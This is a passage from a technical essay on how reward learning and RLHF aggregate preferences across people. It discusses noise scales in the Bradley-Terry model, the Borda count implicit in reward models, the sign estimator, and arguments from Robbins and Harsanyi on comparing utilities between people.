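$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A)-u(B))/s}},$$

where $s$ is the person's noise scale. With a small $s$, they almost always choose the better option. With a very large $s$, they choose almost at random. Papers on reward learning often write $\beta$ for $1/s$ and call it the person's rationality. Solving for the utility difference gives

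$$\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{s} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The left-hand side is the utility gap in units of this person's noise, and the right-hand side contains only the choice frequency, which we can observe.

Suppose Carol chooses A over B 88% of the time and Dan does 62% of the time. The formula gives $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2.0$ for Carol and $\ln(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.5$ for Dan, so Carol seems to care about four times as much about getting A. But if Dan's noise scale is four times Carol's, perhaps because he answers while watching television, their true utility gaps are about equal. If his noise scale is eight times hers, his gap is about twice hers.

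Asking them the same question a million times would give more precise frequencies but would not separate Dan's gap from his noise. If we replace $u$ with $au+b$ and $s$ with $as$, the factor $a$ cancels and every frequency stays the same. Adding options doesn't help, because $a$ cancels for every pair. Choice frequencies, like lotteries, therefore give a cardinal utility on a private scale, and Sen's impossibility result applies unless something else relates people's noise scales to one another.

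Software hides this choice of unit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that much earlier work leaves $\beta$ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. If a system fits a separate model to each person in this way and adds up the results, it computes

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{s_i}$$

instead of the sum of utilities. If Dan is four times as noisy as Carol, he gets a quarter of her weight. Nobody has decided that he should count for less. He loses influence because he pays less attention or finds the interface confusing.

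Even for one person, the method needs a lot of data when the gaps between utilities are large. In the three-person example, Person 1 rates A 10, B 9 and C 1. With a noise scale of 1, they would choose A over B 73% of the time. In 10,000 choices, they would wrongly choose C over B about 3.4 times and C over A about 1.2 times. Telling a gap of 8 from a gap of 9 by direct comparison would take tens of thousands of repetitions. A ladder of intermediate options, each one unit better than the last, would make this easier because people often make mistakes when choosing between neighbouring options.

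Whitfill and Slocum point out that a preference dataset usually contains only one comparison of any two responses. The data therefore don't show how often one response is chosen over the other, and the reward model has to estimate this frequency from similar pairs.

The numbers also depend on the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. If Person 1's errors followed a normal distribution instead, the same frequencies would imply that the gap between B and C is about 5.5 times the gap between A and B, rather than 8 times. So the model recovers cardinal utility only if its assumption about errors is correct, and knowing the order of the options isn't enough to check that assumption.

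A further assumption is that one noise scale applies to all of a person's comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum object that people will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because these frequencies are about the same, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same value. The noise in these comparisons depends on how easy the difference is to see, which has little to do with how much it matters.

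### Teachers who differ in noise

A person's mistakes can be useful evidence about their utilities. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) consider a system that can choose which person, or teacher, to ask. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly reliable teacher always chooses A, and the system never learns that the difference is small. A somewhat less reliable teacher occasionally chooses B, which shows that the options are close.

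In one simulation, a restaurant recommender had to learn how much weight to give cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It could question 21 teachers whose reliability, $\beta$, ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the most informative teacher each time produced better estimates than always asking the most reliable one. The system first asked reliable teachers, who quickly showed which restaurant in a pair was better, and later asked noisier ones to learn how much better it was.

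Barnett and colleagues prove that the system's beliefs converge to the true reward function if every teacher has a positive, finite $\beta$ and the system asks enough random questions. The proof assumes that the system is given each teacher's $\beta$ in advance. Knowing $\beta$ fixes the unit of the reward, which choices alone cannot do because $\beta$ and the reward always appear multiplied together in the model.

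Barnett and colleagues also assume that all teachers share one reward function, which would help even if the noise levels were unknown. If we knew that Carol and Dan had the same utilities, we could conclude from their choices that Dan is four times as noisy. The assumption makes sense for a task on which everybody agrees what is good, but people with the same utilities don't need an aggregation rule. Once Carol and Dan may want different things, we can no longer compare their noise levels. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions to future work.

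Ghosal and colleagues try to measure the noise directly. They give a person a known goal, observe how well the person pursues it, and choose the $\beta$ that fits best. In their study, seven people each pursued five assigned goals in a grid world, both by steering with slippery controls and by comparing routes. The researchers estimated $\beta$ from four of the goals and used it to infer the fifth. Using the estimated $\beta$ instead of setting it to 1 improved inference from the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, on which people rarely made mistakes.

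The method works here because the researchers measured all five goals in the same units, but it would not reveal the scale of a participant's own values. Suppose Dan's noise scale is 4 points when he pursues somebody else's goal. To apply this figure to his own utilities, we would need to know how many points equal one unit of his utility, which is what we wanted to find. We would also have to assume that he is as attentive to an assigned goal as to something he cares about.

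A person may be noisier when steering than when comparing. If the same utilities lie behind both kinds of behaviour, the utility gaps estimated from steering are a constant fraction of those estimated from comparisons, and the system can learn that fraction from the data. This makes a difference in noise easier to measure within one person than between two people, who have no common utility function behind their choices.

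Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were overoptimistic about their chances. With extreme biases, many different reward functions fit the behaviour about equally well, so even the relative sizes of one person's preferences could not be determined.

They recommend underestimating $\beta$ if the correct value is unknown, because a system that overestimates it treats mistakes as deliberate choices and becomes confident in the wrong reward function. This is good advice when learning from one person. But with several people and plenty of data, underestimating one person's $\beta$ (assuming their choices are noisier than they are) inflates the utility gaps the system infers for them, which gives them more influence on a sum of everyone's utilities.

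### Learning the strength of a preference

Other data might reveal strength without relying on mistakes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same annotator. It then trains a utility function to give faster answers a larger utility gap between the preferred option and the other one. Each ranking ends with an artificial entry whose gap is 0, so that the function learns to give preferred options the higher utility. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

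A ranking of gaps contains more information than a ranking of options. If Person 1 prefers B to C more strongly than A to B, then B lies more than halfway from C to A, though not necessarily 8/9 of the way. With a rich enough set of options, however, rankings of gaps determine the utility function up to $au+b$, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, citing a 1955 result. The annotator's overall scale remains unknown, and deliberately comparing response times only within one annotator's answers discards any information about it.

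In tests on synthetic data, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. The results were weaker on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons of language model responses in which 227 annotators also marked each preference as slight or clear. Response time did not help, possibly because annotators spent much of it filling in other fields. Using these strength ratings raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

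The best signal was agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair, which raised the score by 3 points. But agreement is a property of the group. It is complete when all four slightly prefer the same response, and lower when three strongly prefer one response and the fourth strongly prefers the other. The gain is useful for building a better reward model, but it isn't evidence that the method can measure how strongly one person prefers something.

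Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers directly how strong their preferences are. Labellers choose the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For one question about data structures, a labeller valued a proper answer over the error message "#NAME?" at 6.34. For another prompt, where both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative, the figure was 0.13. The reward model then learns to match these amounts instead of just predicting which response labellers choose.

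An answer of $5 represents five times as much utility as an answer of $1 only if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, under this assumption and with enough data, their method selects the best available model. The amounts are hypothetical because nobody had to pay. Some labellers answered relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1 instead of in money. In either case, the data show utility divided by the value of the unit to the labeller, just as choice frequencies show utility divided by noise. Whether a dollar could serve as a common unit between people is a separate question.

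The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments from five labellers, who reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This is not a good test, because the model describes how choices between the same two responses vary and implies nothing about how many large and small gaps a dataset contains. The spelling and medical examples are a better argument against the model.

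Their main experiment compares two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the cardinal version (CDPO) also uses the stated amounts. Labellers judged the responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. CDPO favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16; both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.

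This is the most direct evidence that people's stated amounts predict the trade-offs they would make. The result may be somewhat too favourable, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the full dataset. The CDPO and DPO models ranked the right response higher about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When they weighted each case by the stated amount, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%, though DPO did better on matters of style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%. CDPO's win rate is more than 50% higher, but both rates are low and the paper gives no error bars. These results fit the theory, since knowing how strong preferences are should help more with setting priorities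 than with identifying the better response.

Because the paper models only the developer's preference, the five labellers' answers all measure what the developer wants. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying a reward function by a constant changes nothing. But their theorem allows only one constant for the whole function. Dividing Carol's amounts by 2 and Dan's by 10 changes the trade-off between the prompts that Carol judged and those that Dan judged.

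This correction is sensible if the labellers saw similar prompts and differ only in how they use numbers, but if Dan really cared more about the responses, it would erase that difference.

### Does each person have a single scale?

People often describe having several values and may not have worked out how to trade them off, whereas this section has so far assumed that each person has a single utility function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate scale for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, and then learn how much weight each person gives to each value.

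In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

$$2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4,$$

so they take the motorway, although it is worse on the value with the larger weight.

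The weights are meaningful only relative to the units of the values. If we measured fuel consumption in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6. With the same weights, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would go through the city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this. Their proof that learned scales can replace the true ones holds only if all the values are multiplied by the same factor, although a different constant may be added to each.

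Combining one person's values resembles aggregating utilities across people, except that the person's own choices can determine the values' relative weights. With the original scores, a driver who takes the motorway must give efficiency less than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability, and further choices would narrow the range. Carol's choices can show how much sustainability she would give up for efficiency, but not how much of her own utility is worth one unit of Dan's.

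To learn the scales, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose asking experts how much better one course of action is than another on a single value. They convert the answers to numbers with the Bradley-Terry formula, but treat the numbers as measurements of strength instead of choice frequencies. This avoids the noise scale only if the experts use the same unit for every value. If they rated efficiency from 1 to 10 and sustainability from 1 to 5, the questionnaire's design would affect the exchange rate between the two values. The system can correct for this when it later learns a person's weights from their choices, but the weights will then partly reflect the length of the rating scales.

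A weighted sum also assumes that a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another. It doesn't fit someone who refuses to trade any amount of safety for convenience, unless safety's weight is so large that convenience hardly affects the total. If they use convenience only to break exact ties in safety, and both vary continuously, no single utility function can represent their preferences. Their ranking is still complete and transitive, but it violates the continuity axiom required by the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction.

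The tests in the paper can't show how common such people are, because all the agents in them were simulated and programmed to follow weighted sums. Some were firefighters, who balance professional caution against saving lives, and others were drivers on a road network based on Shanghai. The paper leaves to future work how well the model describes real human decisions.

One could test whether a person's utilities lie on a single scale by measuring them in several ways. Person 1's choices between lotteries place B at 8/9 of the way from C to A. If there is a single scale, their choice frequencies and the amounts they would pay should give the same ratio. If the ratios differ, attitudes to risk, visible differences between the options or the changing value of money may be distorting some of the measurements, or there may be no single scale.

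Even a perfect list of a person's weights doesn't show how much they care about their values overall. Weights of 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can make everybody's weights add up to 1 without changing what anyone does. If the value scales are the same for everyone, the weights can show that Carol cares more about efficiency, relative to sustainability, than Dan does. But someone who cares ten times as much as Dan about both values would have the same weights as Dan.

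## What pooled comparisons from many people reveal

Most preference datasets for language models contain only a few answers from each of many people, and developers rarely record who gave which answer. They are left with a win rate for each pair of responses, the share of answers that favour the first response. When they fit a single reward model to these pooled answers, as in standard RLHF, they apply an aggregation rule that nobody chose.

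### The Borda count inside a reward model

The fit picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. To see which rule this amounts to, suppose there are unlimited answers about one prompt, each comparison pits two random responses from a fixed pool against each other, and the fit can set the reward $r(y)$ of every response $y$ freely. Let $P(y,z)$ be the win rate of $y$ against $z$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, so that the model predicts a win rate of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Each pair adds

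$$-P(y,z)\ln\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(z,y)\ln\sigma(r(z)-r(y))$$

to the total that the fit minimises.

1. If we raise $r(y)$ slightly, this term changes at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y,z)$, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
2. At the minimum, a small change in $r(y)$ makes no difference to the total. Averaged over the opponents $z$, the predicted and actual win rates of $y$ must therefore be equal:

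$$\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))] = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y,z)].$$

3. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random opponent. If we count a response against itself as a tie, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. One response therefore gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

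Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation also follows the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

The table applies the result to the three-person example, with each policy's Borda score taken over the other two policies.

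| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, no noise | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | Tie |
| Borda score, noise scale of 1 | 43.0% | 58.9% | 48.0% | B, C, A |
| Sum of utilities | 13 | 20 | 14 | B, C, A |
| Borda score, noise scale of 1, Person 3's utilities multiplied by 10 | 47.5% | 54.5% | 48.0% | B, C, A |
| Sum, Person 3's utilities multiplied by 10 | 31 | 29 | 104 | C, A, B |

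If nobody makes mistakes, the answers show only how each person ranks the policies, and the three policies tie. With some noise, Person 1 chooses A over B only 73% of the time, so this weak preference counts for less than a strong one, and the reward model happens to rank the policies in the same order as the sums. But noise reveals the strength of a preference only when people are close to undecided. Person 3 already chose C nearly every time, so their answers would hardly change if they cared ten times as much, and the reward model would still rank B first.

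Real reward models depart from the ideal case because the same parameters determine the rewards of all responses, so each reward can't be set freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. Developers also often replace the answers about each pair with the majority answer before fitting the model. In the ideal case, that changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win.

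### Why win rates do not determine average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose developer asks students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the students come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose 80% of them lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but students prefer the response without it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

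Pooled comparisons can fail to rank the response with the highest average utility first, even when a majority prefers it to each alternative. In the earlier example with a paraphrase, three annotators ranked the responses A, B, B′ and two ranked them B, B′, A. Suppose the three give A, B and B′ utilities of 10, 1 and 0, and the two give B, B′ and A utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A then has the highest average utility and beats both rivals by majority vote, but B has the highest Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no other algorithm can reliably recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons.

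As an example, people in each of these populations choose between responses $y$ and $z$ according to the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1.

| Population | Win rate of $y$ | Average utility of $y$ minus that of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| A third prefer $y$ by 4, two thirds prefer $z$ by 1.05 | 50% | 0.63 |
| A third prefer $z$ by 4, two thirds prefer $y$ by 1.05 | 50% | −0.63 |

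In the second population, the third who prefer $y$ choose it 98.2% of the time and the others choose it 25.9% of the time, for an average of 50%. An algorithm given only the win rate must return the same answer for all three populations, although $y$ is better in one and $z$ in another. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm the 50%. If the strong preference in the second population were 40 units instead of 4, the average difference would rise to 12.6, but the win rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

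Halpern and colleagues say the cause is the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. If it were a straight line, the pooled win rate would depend only on the average gap. The logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so it compresses large gaps more than small ones.

The figure of 0.63 also depends on a shared scale, in which one unit of noise is worth the same to everyone. If the two thirds who prefer $z$ have twice the noise scale of the others, the same choice frequencies mean they prefer $z$ by 2.1. The average difference is then (4 − 4.2)/3, or about −0.07, so $z$ is better.

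*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examines who loses influence when one model is fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons. In its example, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer the other by much more. The first option's win rate stays above 51% however strong the minority's preference is. The paper also shows that, with normally distributed data and utilities that are linear in a response's features, the fit finds a weighted average of people's utility vectors. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people with strong preferences get less weight because their answers are more predictable.

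In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's weight shrinks in proportion as their utility vector gets longer, so the product of the two levels off instead of falling to zero. This limits the influence of people with extremely strong preferences, much as an ordinary vote would, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the fit ignores them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ordinary fit recovers the order of average utilities when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. That assumption may hold for responses that differ only in small matters of taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant, on which people differ far more than on most other content.

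They propose detecting such disagreement by learning a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. To test this, they used a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts tested, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring responses by the low end of the learned distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

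This method gives a useful warning, but it doesn't solve the identification problem. It can infer a spread from pooled data only because it assumes that the utilities one person assigns to two responses are independent draws. If opposing groups of equal size cancel out on every pair, every win rate is 50% and any amount of disagreement fits the data equally well.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues respond to the impossibility by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for every group whose gap between $y$ and $z$ is larger than average by some amount, another group of the same size has a gap that is smaller than average by the same amount.

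If the average gap is zero, two such groups have gaps of $d$ and $-d$. Their chances of choosing $y$ are $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$, which add up to 1, so the overall win rate is 50%. Raising the average gap makes everybody more likely to choose $y$. So under symmetry, most answers favour the response with the higher average utility.

The sign estimator uses this by looking for the utility function that predicts the winner in the most comparisons. The usual Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how confident each prediction is, and this dependence mixes up large and small gaps. Counting correct predictions provides no gradient for training, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen as training proceeds, and they leave the rest of the RLHF pipeline unchanged. They aim to recover only the order of average utilities or, if utilities are linear, the direction of the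 average utility vector.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs. From these probabilities, the researchers calculated a utility vector for each persona and treated the average as the true vector.

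| | Ordinary fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average vector | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Same, with differences between personas greatly exaggerated | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the personas' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so this result is some evidence that the method tolerates moderate violations. However, the personas are a language model's impressions of people, and they differed little. The probabilities for two random personas on a random question differed by an average of 10 percentage points.

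Symmetry is least plausible when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, because the distribution is then lopsided, and these are the cases that make average utility attractive. The sign estimator would leave out the Pell Grant, as the ordinary fit does, and would give a tie in all three populations in the table above. Majority cycles are a partial test of symmetry. Under symmetry, majorities follow average utility and can't form a cycle, so the utilities in the three-person example, which do produce a cycle, aren't symmetric.

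Aouad and colleagues justify their target with Harsanyi's theorem and the added requirement that society treat everyone symmetrically. They acknowledge in a footnote that Harsanyi's utilities are over lotteries, while theirs are over outcomes that are certain. The theorem also doesn't determine how to scale one person's utilities relative to another's. Their model sets these scales by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, an assumption that Harsanyi's premises don't support.

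The method may work under a weaker assumption. Suppose noise scales vary, but true utilities in every group of equally noisy people are spread symmetrically around the same average. The argument above then works for each group, and the majority still favours the response with the higher average utility. Inattentive people would still have a say in which response wins. But the symmetry has to hold on the true common scale, and comparisons can't show whether it does.

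### Asking each person more than once

A 50% win rate can mean that people disagree, or that they don't care and the questionnaire made them choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity. Tracking several answers from the same person is one way to reduce it.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest results. It represents each response as a list of features and each person as a vector of weights on those features, called the person's type. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The paper assumes that every type vector has length 1 and that the developer can construct pairs of responses that differ in any direction in feature space. The main results also assume that people answer without noise.

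Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find average utility. The directions a person accepts fill the half of the space centered on their type vector, so the average of those directions points the same way as the vector. This average has the same length for everybody. The average across the population is therefore a known multiple of the average type vector, which the developer can use to calculate the average utility of any response.

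This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result. In a dataset that compares only $y$ and $z$, a gap of 4 and a gap of 40 look almost the same. But in the model of Ge and colleagues, the size of a gap depends only on the angle between the person's type vector and the difference between the responses, and comparing responses that differ in other directions reveals that angle.

However, if opposite types balance, the developer learns nothing from one comparison per person about how much people disagree. Suppose half of one population loves long answers and the other half loves short ones, while everyone cares only slightly about formality. In another population, formality divides people and length hardly matters. Every question splits both populations evenly.

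Each person now compares two pairs of responses that differ mainly in length. The longer response is slightly more formal in the first pair and slightly less formal in the second. In the first population, nearly everybody picks the longer response both times or the shorter one both times. In the second, nearly everybody picks the longer response once. The longer response still wins 50% of the time in both populations, but we can tell the populations apart by checking whether each person chose the same length both times.

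Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of types. One answer per person determines the population average of every odd-degree expression in the weights, such as a weight or its cube, but people with opposite weights cancel out in these averages. Measures of spread depend on even-degree expressions, such as squares. Each of these is a product of two odd-degree expressions, and pairs of answers from the same person determine the average of that product. Two answers per person are also enough for higher powers, although estimating those takes more people.

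Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis found much the same for answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, where one comparison per person can't support objectives that give weight to equality, but two can identify the distribution of types under mild conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same work as a case for "ternary" feedback rather than more pairs. If "ternary" means ranking three responses, the two accounts are close, because such a ranking also links several comparisons to one person.

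Halpern and colleagues also report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that letting people choose the best of three responses gives nearly complete identification under suitable structural conditions. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both populations. But if people choose the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

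Response times could also distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique and others that uses response times, but Kaufmann and colleagues got no benefit from them on their real dataset.

Developers could instead ask whether a person strongly prefers one response. Ge and colleagues prove that one such question per person identifies the whole distribution of types, for almost any threshold of what counts as strong. But the threshold must be the same utility gap for everyone. If Carol says "strongly" even when her preference is mild, and Dan says it only when the gap is very large, the method will record their different uses of the word as a difference in values.

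### Which results assume equal units

Choices alone can't separate a person's utilities from their noise scale, even if people choose among three responses or answer more questions. So any method that computes an average utility must get its common unit from an assumption.

| Data | What they identify | What makes units equal |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons, ordinary fit | Order of Borda scores | Not needed for this order |
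| Pooled comparisons, sign estimator | Order of average utilities, under symmetry | Symmetry on a common scale |
| One noiseless comparison per person, in all directions | Average type vector | Type vectors of length 1 |
| Two noiseless comparisons per person, in all directions | Distribution of types | Type vectors of length 1 |
| Two Bradley-Terry comparisons per person | Distribution of utilities relative to noise | Equal noise scales |
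| Best-of-three choices | How people's utilities for different responses go together | An added convention |
| Response times | Strength of preference relative to speed | Equal speed at equal strength |

These assumptions can lead to different decisions. Suppose Carol's true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and Dan's are 0 and 4. Response $y$ has features 2 and 0, and response $z$ has features 0 and 1. The true utilities add up to 2 for $y$ and 4 for $z$, so $z$ wins. If we shorten Dan's vector to length 1, the sums are 2 and 1, so $y$ wins. Ge and colleagues give everyone's vector the same length because rankings don't reveal scale. That is a good reason to fix some length for each person, but it doesn't show that the lengths should be equal.

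The choice of unit also explains why Ge and colleagues can recover average utility from one comparison per person, while Aouad and colleagues find the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit biased. If people answer without noise and the questions cover all directions evenly, that fit points in the same direction as the average of everyone's vectors, each rescaled to length 1. This is the right answer if all vectors should have length 1, but it is biased if a longer vector represents a person with more at stake.

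Even without equal units, the distribution of types shows which groups exist, how large they are, and how each group trades one feature against another. For a rule that treats people alike, this is as informative as a list of everybody's private cardinal utilities. Sen's impossibility result applies to such a list, so two comparisons per person give a developer more information than pooled win rates, but premise 2 still holds.

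Objectives that account for inequality also need a common zero. Ge and colleagues consider one such objective, average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation across people. Suppose two types of people are equally common, one with weights 1 and 0 on two features and the other with weights 0 and 1. Response $y$ has features 2 and 2, and response $z$ has features 4 and 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives 2 for $y$ and 1 for $z$.

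Adding 3 to the second feature of every response amounts to measuring that feature from a different starting point. Differences between responses stay the same, so nobody's answers change. But the scores become 2 for $y$ and 4 for $z$, and the winner changes. Average utility alone would favour $z$ both times, because the shift raises every response's average by 1.5.

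## Ways of putting different people's utilities on one scale

People's choices don't determine the size of each person's unit of utility, so a system that adds up different people's utilities has to get the units from another source. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that no observation could supply them.

### Robbins's challenge and the replies

Robbins was attacking a familiar argument for redistribution. Its premise is that the more income people have, the less they value a little more of it. Its supporters inferred that a pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins accepted the premise for a single person but denied that it implies anything about how one person's utility compares with another's.

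If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask A or watch what A does. Neither method helps if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Each may claim to be more satisfied, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that a blood test wouldn't settle the question either, because it would test their blood and not their satisfaction.

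Robbins conceded that people constantly compare satisfactions in daily life. But they do it differently in different times and places, which he took as evidence that the comparisons are conventions. People in Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If somebody from another civilisation insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, Robbins thought we could be indignant but could not refute the claim.

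Disagreements about incomes and castes prove less than Robbins thought, because people who have them still agree that someone on fire is suffering more than a bystander with an itch. They judge this from faces, words and behaviour, the same evidence that convinces them other people feel anything at all. A sceptic who accepts this evidence for the existence of other minds but rejects it for comparisons between them has to explain why.

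Everyday judgment is too coarse. In the three-person example, B stops having the highest sum once we multiply Person 3's numbers by more than 5/3, and nobody can look at strangers and judge their feelings about policies that precisely.

Robbins said that governments must justify comparisons of people's utilities by convenience or moral obligation instead of science, but not that they should stop making them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he described the dispute's practical implications as very slender. Economists nevertheless became wary of the subject. Narens and Luce (1983) saw only modest progress on it, and Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, still complained of a strong bias against comparisons. For an AI developer, Robbins's position means that choosing a common unit for people's utilities is a moral decision, which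 collecting more data won't settle.

Harsanyi proposed comparing people's utilities by having an observer imagine an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer then has what philosophers call extended preferences, which are preferences about positions such as "being Person 3 under policy C". If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they put all nine positions in the three-person example on one cardinal scale.

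But this scale reflects one observer's preferences, and another observer may rank the positions differently. Somebody who values calm may think it worse to be an anxious person who gets their way than a placid person who doesn't. Harsanyi expected fully informed observers to agree because the same psychological laws shape everyone's tastes, but two people can agree completely about what causes a taste and still disagree about how good it is to satisfy it.

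Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend extended preferences as intelligible but doubt that they can put different people's utilities on one scale. They argue that, depending on how one develops it, the theory conflicts with the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, yields too few comparisons, or has other features that are hard to accept. An AI system could still ask people which positions they would rather be in, but it would then have to aggregate their answers.

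### Equal range and equal variance

In practice, developers and economists use formulas that each treat some quantity as equal between people and take that quantity, or a multiple of it, as the unit.

| Method | Person $i$'s utility becomes | Treated as equal between people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | $(u_i-\min u_i)/(\max u_i-\min u_i)$ | The gap between the best and worst options |
| Equal variance | $(u_i-\bar u_i)/\sigma_i$ | The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of utilities across options |
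| Equal noise | $u_i/s_i$ | The noise scale $s_i$ |
| Just noticeable differences | The number of noticeable steps up from some baseline | The smallest difference a person notices |
| Money | $u_i/\lambda_i$ | The value $\lambda_i$ of an extra dollar |
| Shared rating anchors | The rating as given | The meaning of the points on the rating scale |

The result of equal range, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, depended on how people rated policy D. It can also change when an option is removed. With A, B and C, the sums are 1.11, 1.89 and 1.22, so B beats A. If we drop C, each person has one remaining option at 1 and the other at 0, and A beats B by 2 to 1. The order of A and B therefore depends on C, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

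Equal variance has the same problem. With all three policies, the sums are −0.70 for A, 1.13 for B and −0.43 for C, so B wins. Without C, A wins by 1 to −1. When only two options are left, each person has a single gap between utilities, and a method that rescales over those two options makes that gap the same size for everyone. Adding the rescaled utilities is then equivalent to a majority vote, and these three people's majority votes form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that every method of this kind produces cycles if it rescales utilities afresh for each decision.

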